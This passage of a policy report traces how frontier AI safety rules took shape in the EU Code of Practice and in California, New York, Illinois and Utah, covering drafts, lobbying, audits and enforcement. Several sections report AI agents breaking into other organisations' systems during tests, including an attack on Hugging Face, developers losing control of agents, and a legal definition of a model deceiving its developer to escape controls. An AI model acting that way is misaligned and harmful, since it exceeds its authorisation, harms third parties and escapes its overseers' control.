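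These critics recovered part of what they had lost. Under the final text, a signatory must always assess the four listed risks, and must also look for others, starting from the categories in the Act's definition. If it finds that its model could cause discrimination on a systemic scale, it must assess that risk too. But the developer decides whether the risk is systemic, which leaves a company some room to avoid the assessment. The Commission appears to take the wider category seriously. When enforcement began in August 2026, it named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four listed risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

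### How the rule on external evaluation changed

In an external evaluation, people outside the company test a model for dangerous capabilities. This matters because a developer has a commercial reason to find its own model safe. All four versions of the Code called for some outside testing, and the main disagreement was over when a developer could skip it.

The November 2024 draft committed developers to sufficient independent expert testing before release but did not specify how much was enough. The December draft kept outside assessment. The March draft required it before release unless the developer could consider the model sufficiently safe. It also called for developers to help independent researchers study the model after release.

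The final Code lets developers skip external evaluation in two cases. A developer can skip it for a given risk if the model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as another model that has already been fully assessed. A developer can also skip it after looking early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finding none. In that second case, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

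Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and testing a slightly cheaper version of a known model may reveal little. But the developer runs the search, assesses the applicants and makes the first judgement about whether two models are similar, so a company in a hurry could use the exceptions more widely than the chairs intended.

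It is harder to say who obtained these changes than it is for discrimination. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had resisted external evaluation, but did not name companies or clauses. The exceptions suit developers, but the basic requirement survived all four versions, so the industry won at most a partial concession.

The same representative said that resistance on copyright was far stronger. The second draft would have made developers carry out "copyright due diligence" on third-party data sets. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft called only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. A ban on uses of the model that infringe copyright became a requirement to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Writers' groups had wanted a list of every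 title used in training, because an author who does not know that a developer used her book cannot complain about it.

The US government also objected to European regulation. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that it could kill AI, and in April the US Mission to the EU told the Commission in a letter that the Code was excessively burdensome. Virkkunen had already promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

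### The final Code and who signed it

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and related guidelines on 18 July, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The guidelines explain who has duties under the Act. A company that modifies another developer's model, for example, generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

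That month, the Commission also issued the template for the public summary of training content. Developers use it to list their main data collections and describe their other sources. An author can learn from a summary that a developer used a certain collection of books, but may not learn whether her own book was in it.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Google had earlier cast doubt on its participation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright provisions an overreach.

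Meta refused to sign any of the three chapters. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made similar complaints about the second draft, and the concessions in later versions did not change its position. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and model access than signatories.

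The developers' best bargaining tool was probably the threat that they would not sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, so the drafters wanted to offer them enough to get them to sign. Civil society groups could also walk out, as Reporters Without Borders did, but their leaving did not threaten the Code in the same way.

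### The first requests for information

In the year before the Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models, AI Office staff discussed risk assessments with developers and suggested improvements. The office calls these talks technical compliance dialogues, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them as a "first tool of choice" that would continue after August 2026. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

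The Commission first used its formal powers in late August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It sent requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as a spokesman told Borak (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered two subjects:

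- Safety and security. The Commission asked certain developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.
- Copyright. It asked companies that had not published the summary of their training content, or had not answered informal questions, how they comply with EU copyright rules.

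The argument over the clause on external evaluators mattered because a developer may now have to justify to a regulator its use of the two exceptions that the chairs settled in 2025.

Sources disagree about when the requests went out. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) give 24 August, while a law firm's article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since Euractiv published its interview with Virkkunen about the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from her LinkedIn post about them on the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports.

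The August requests to model developers were binding, although there is some confusion about this. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as chatbots, a company may ignore a "simple" request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. For models, however, the European Commission's *Article 91*, in the consolidated text of the Act, states that the developer "shall supply" the information, and the article has no voluntary version. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for failing to comply with such a request, up to the same maximum as for other breaches.

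Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores the second. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

The Commission did not publish the companies' names. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. But signing the Code did not guarantee an exemption from formal requests. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for information. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the requests had also gone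 to Chinese firms and that the Commission was reviewing the replies.

If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict the model's sale in the EU. Another regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, governs the tests and any proceedings that might lead to a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers, among other things, how a developer must give technical access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how a company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

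### From Article 55 to a checklist

A developer may now have to read several documents to learn what the Act requires. For example, if its new model is very good at finding flaws in software, Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce the risk that criminals will use the model for large cyberattacks, but does not specify who inside the company should be responsible.

The second document is the Code. Commitment 8, in the chapter on safety and security, deals with responsibility for systemic risk, and its first part, Measure 8.1, divides that responsibility into four roles. In this company, the division might look like this:

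| Role in Measure 8.1 | What the person or group does | Who might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervises how the company handles systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manages the cyberattack risk from day to day | The head of research or of the product |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the risk owner and checks the work | A chief risk officer who does not run the product |
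| Risk assurance | Tells the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate | The head of internal audit |

The company must also describe this division in its safety framework, under Measure 1.1, and submit the framework to the AI Office through a secure online platform. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

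Measure 8.1 is far more specific than Article 55, but it raises new questions, such as whether one person can hold two of the roles in a small company. On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report covers all of Commitment 8 but concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the measure much as a court would interpret a statute, by examining the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the measure's purpose. It also compares the measure with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a list of priorities and a detailed checklist.

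These layers make the duty easier to carry out, because a compliance officer can work through a checklist but not through Article 55. They also make it harder to be sure what the duty is, because the officer has to track a binding statute, a voluntary code and a report of recommendations. A change to the Code's four roles would make the checklist out of date. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, can divide responsibility differently, but it would then have to persuade the AI Office that its arrangement satisfies Article 55.

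## How California went from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, before the EU had chosen anyone to draft its Code of Practice. The bill would have written detailed duties for frontier developers directly into California law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and a year later he signed SB 53, a much lighter bill also by Wiener.

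### What SB 1047 would have required

According to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), the bill as introduced made developers judge a model's safety before training it, report safety incidents, and answer to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) set out the details in its analysis of the version of 20 March:

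- Coverage. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks.
- Safety plans. Before training, a developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as enabling cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could not do so had to write a safety and security protocol and give it to the division.
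- Shutdown. That developer also had to be able to switch the model off completely.
- Release. A developer could not release a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
- Liability. After harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek damages, deletion of the model, and a fine of up to 10% of its development cost, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $200 million, that meant up to $20 million and then $60 million.

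The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model.

The March version required the division to accredit auditors but did not require developers to be audited. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. By then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

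### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, in a letter that it did not support SB 1047 as written but would support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed (Anthropic, 2024).

Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 was that the state could sue a developer whose safety plan fell short of the required standard even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Its own policy had taken months to write, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

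Anthropic proposed that each developer write and publish its own plan. The state would step in before a catastrophe only if a developer had no plan, did not follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. For example, if a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, and the developer's plan had omitted a test that its competitors all ran, the developer could share liability with the terrorist.

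Wicks's committee passed an amended bill in mid-August. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the result as halfway between the original bill and its own version.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but some of its powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly done, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
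| Make the quality of the safety plan count in liability cases | Done |
| Drop the customer checks for computing clusters | Not done |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not done |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not done |

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. This makes Anthropic's influence easier to establish than Google's or Microsoft's on the EU Code, where the drafters never explained the changes. After the amendments, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it said it was not certain and did not fully endorse the bill.

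### Who wanted a signature and who wanted a veto

The rest of the industry mostly opposed the bill, even after the amendments. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle national security risks and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Google opposed it too. Meta worried most about the bill's effect on open-source models. Its deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, also complained that the bill relied on "standards that do not exist", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the US lead in technology.

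Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Opposition from his own party made it politically easier for him to reject a bill that Democrats had written. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress said the August amendments added flexibility but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

Academics disagreed about the bill. Yoshua Bengio, who would later help draft the EU Code, and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said it would harm academic research and open-source development. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign it.

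In three surveys by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, between 59% and 70% of Californians supported the bill. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The chamber's question included the claim that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Probably few respondents knew the bill well enough to notice this, so neither side's polls are a reliable measure of public opinion.

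The legislature was less divided. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom gave three main reasons. A law that covered only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large system doing something trivial. He also wrote that the rules needed to be based on better evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. Newsom rejected the argument that California should leave the subject to Congress, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

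### How the expert group changed the terms

Newsom then asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models: Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, took public comments until 8 April, and released its final report on 17 June.

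Companies and safety groups could therefore argue again about audits and thresholds, this time before a panel that had to justify its advice with evidence. The panel did not endorse any bill. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and its early text dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency rules based on the panel's work.

SB 53 includes "some" of the group's recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). This description is more precise than the one in *California Adopts Landmark AI Law* (Touma, 2025), which calls the recommendations the basis of the bill.

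| What the working group advised | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and how they reduce them | Requires published safety frameworks and a report on each new model |
| Combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary reports from users | Requires developers to report and lets the public do so |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk |
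| Allow for changes to both the thresholds and the type of threshold | Provides for recommendations to the legislature each year |
| Have independent experts evaluate safety practices | Requires developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but not to use any |
| Avoid generic tests of company size | Uses annual revenue |

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the working group's warning that a small company, such as China's DeepSeek, could build a risky model. Newsom had made much the same criticism of SB 1047, but SB 53, which he signed, did little to address it. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 computing operations and adds a revenue test, which excludes even more developers from its main duties. The two bills differ most in how much they require of the companies they cover.

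### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside evaluators, protects model weights, and manages models that only its own staff use. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented this as putting the industry's voluntary commitments into law.

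The law requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard for what the framework must contain. A company that promises to have outsiders test whether every new model could help with biological weapons violates the law if it skips the test, while a competitor that openly says it does not use outside testers probably breaks no rule. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

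Each new model needs a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers give only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, while large ones also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

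The usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is the 15 days that Anthropic had requested in 2024. The definition of an incident is narrow:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage;
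- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these, the test for deception, can apply before anyone is harmed. Nobody was reported injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack unless the agents' conduct met that test.

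SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the attorney general can sue over the other duties. The penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers, is at most $1 million per violation.

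### What the legislature removed in September 2025

Some of these limits date from the last weeks of the negotiations. The Assembly committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists cuts that legislators made after the committee approved an earlier version 10–0.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
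| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can change the scope | A state agency | The attorney general | The legislature |

The committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns", without naming the company or association behind each one. The most likely sources are the bill's registered opponents, which included the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the software industry's trade association. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it. These three thanked legislators for recent improvements but did not claim credit for the removal of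 the audits.

Anthropic's role is harder to judge. It asked legislators to remove contractors from SB 1047's whistleblower rules, and SB 53 leaves them out. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, and no available record shows that it asked for the exclusion in 2025. The exclusion matters because outside testers, who may be the first to discover a dangerous capability, are usually contractors.

The opponents did not get everything. They wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for incident reports, and clearer limits on responsibility for models that other companies had modified. They still called the $1 million fine excessive for a "possible paperwork error".

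### How auditors came back in 2026

Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, a year after the legislature dropped mandatory audits and less than two months after the Hugging Face attack. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether an AI company's systems and internal controls comply with state law. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. Bauer-Kahan said that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

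The idea predates both bills. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed what they called regulatory markets. The government would set a goal, such as keeping the risk of a serious accident below a certain level, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the goal.

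Supporters expected private regulators to hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency could. Developers could choose the most lenient regulator, however, so the system depends on a government that can recognise poor work by regulators and is willing to punish it. In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic suggested private regulators as one way to give safety plans more force, and linked to a later version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

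SB 813 adopts the licensing of auditors but does not require developers to hire one. The non-profit Fathom promoted an early version in 2025 that would have given certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims. Under the final law, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer might hire an auditor to strengthen its defence in court, but it cannot know in advance how much the audit will help.

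AB 1405 is stricter, though its duties fall on auditors. From 2029, anyone carrying out an audit needed to comply with California's AI laws must be registered. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. Someone who held a responsible job in the relevant part of an AI company must wait 12 months before auditing that work. Auditors must also keep their reports for at least ten years.

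Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance opposed the bills, objecting that California was creating its own auditing rules before national and international standards were settled. OpenAI's support is a clear change from 2024, but voluntary audits place little burden on it, and most large developers would prefer one set of national rules to many state ones.

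On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws, with parts of the new system due to start in 2027. He also asked for expert advice by 16 November on several stronger measures: stationing verification organisations inside frontier companies and having them check safety frameworks, wider reporting of cases in which a company loses control of a model, and a government-verified "kill switch". SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, also included a shutdown requirement.

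### How California has used its powers

California does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 by name. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, after opening an investigation in September and serving a subpoena. He brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers all businesses, and public nuisance law. Three news reports on the suit mention no claim under SB 53: Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

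The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety practices. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

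Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they do not require a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. They also let a court order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation. SB 53 was supposed to fill a gap in existing law, yet the state's first major case over a frontier model seems to depend on statutes that do not mention AI.

The lawsuit also suggests that the industry's economic importance does not guarantee lenient treatment. The Los Angeles Times reported that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money had helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

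### A weakened bill or one that could pass

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it was the strongest bill Newsom would sign. SB 1047 had comfortable majorities in both houses, so the governor was the main obstacle, and he had shown he would veto a broad bill. A lighter law at least gave California enforceable safety frameworks while Congress had passed nothing comparable. Anthropic preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

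Critics can also quote Anthropic, which warned in August 2024 that with transparency alone, developers could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. The company also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 imposes fines for breaking a published plan, but it adds no new liability for a catastrophe that results from a weak one.

Compromise is a convincing reason for dropping SB 1047's liability rules, release ban and new agency, because Newsom had vetoed a bill built around them. It is a much weaker reason for dropping the audits. Newsom's own experts had emphasised independent evaluation, the audits would not have started until 2030, and there is no public evidence that he would have vetoed SB 53 over them. Without audits, the state also had to rely on developers' own accounts of their safety work, the same problem that Newsom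 asked his experts to address in September 2026.

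## How New York, Illinois and Utah handled similar bills

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the Illinois legislature passed one in May 2026. A Republican legislator proposed similar rules in Utah, but his bill failed after the White House opposed it.

### What New York passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Much like SB 1047, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill would have required developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and would have barred them from releasing a model if they determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes critical harm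 as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 has no such ban on release. If Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill unchanged, New York would have had the strictest frontier AI law in the country.

### How the governor rewrote the bill

A New York governor can renegotiate a bill that both houses have passed. The legislature may wait months before it formally delivers a bill to the governor, and the RAISE Act reached Hochul only in December. She could sign it, veto it, or offer a "chapter amendment", in which she signs the bill and legislators agree to pass a second one that changes it. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, note that Hochul has often used this process as an alternative to a veto. This gives her leverage, because sponsors who reject her terms may end up with no law.

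In her opening offer, Hochul replaced the bill's entire text with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). One person involved told Transformer that there was little difference between signing this version and a veto (*New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). The two sides seemed to reach a stalemate at first, but City & State (2025) reports that legislators eventually won a handful of changes that strengthened the California text.

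Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the agreed amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the June text.

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
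| Dangerous models | No release if the developer finds an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on release |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for a later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

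The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to fewer events. The June bill covered any safety incident affecting a frontier model, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which in most cases requires that someone has already been hurt.

The new office may prove to be the sponsors' most valuable gain. It belongs to the department that supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers pay its costs, and each must file a statement of its owners and contacts every two years. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office can also write regulations and consider further reporting duties, such as what a company must disclose after an incident, whereas California's legislature kept such decisions for itself.

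### Why New York copied California

Hochul said the law created a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). This aim is reasonable because developers sell the same models in New York and California. Tech:NYC (2025), New York City's technology trade group, praised the alignment with California for the same reason.

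Lobbying is the other likely explanation. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks, and that well-funded groups had paid for online advertisements and text messages against the bill. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that Hochul's proposal removed key provisions the industry opposed. Unnamed sources suggested to The American Prospect that she had let the bill sit for months to extract as much as possible from both sides. The bill's supporters had also held a fundraiser for her.

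But Transformer's sources said that Hochul's proposal ignored the wishes of Tech:NYC, a local industry group, which had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. She may have valued SB 53 mainly because another Democratic governor had signed it and its wording had already survived a year of bargaining. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws a week before she signed the RAISE Act, and a text shared by two large states was probably easier to defend than a new one.

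### How Illinois added audits

Illinois legislators began 2026 with several competing ideas. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's first bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), stayed close to California's model. Representative Daniel Didech proposed third-party audits and child protection plans in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), Senator Bill Cunningham's bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would instead have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules.

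The bill that passed, SB 315, combines California's framework with mandatory audits and has no liability shield. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), which cites NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president should have passed a similar law, but many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

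The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The process works as follows:

- The developer chooses an auditor with experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
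- The auditor gets access to the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer can make it read them on site and forbid copying.
- The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

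These audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety framework. They will help less if the framework itself is weak, because the Illinois law, like SB 53, sets no minimum standard for frameworks. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out that Illinois has no licensing system for auditors.

Still, Illinois succeeded in requiring audits, which California and New York had dropped. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 and that New York initially passed a similar one. New York's amended RAISE Act does not require audits.

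### How Utah's bill failed

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in Utah in January 2026. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, and whistleblower protections. Going beyond frontier risks, it would also have required a child protection plan from any large developer whose chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Fiefia told the House about a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life.

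A Utah House committee approved the bill by 8 votes to 0 on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February the White House sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. Its one-sentence body calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, and contains no legal argument or request for amendments. White House officials had also told Fiefia in several conversations that no change would make the bill acceptable, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*.

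The bill never reached the state Senate, although some accounts, including Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), say it died there. House Majority Leader Casey Snider had moved to "circle" it, which puts a bill on hold without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows that on 6 March the House filed it among the bills it had not passed. The confusion may have arisen because the memo went to a Senate leader.

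The order of events makes the memo's effect harder to judge. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the memo came days before the hold, but the record in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the hold to 5 February, a week before the memo. The memo therefore cannot have caused the original hold, although earlier private pressure might have. The memo could still have discouraged House leaders from reviving the bill. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns and that legislators would keep studying the subject.

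Not all Utah Republicans accepted this pressure. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Governor Spencer Cox publicly objected to White House interference. A separate bill on companion chatbots passed the House while HB 286 was stalled, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. On 23 June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary, and he is now a senator-elect. The primary was not a vote on HB 286, but his dispute with the White House evidently did not end his political career. He may introduce another bill in the Senate, which never voted on HB 286.

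### What one developer owes in three states

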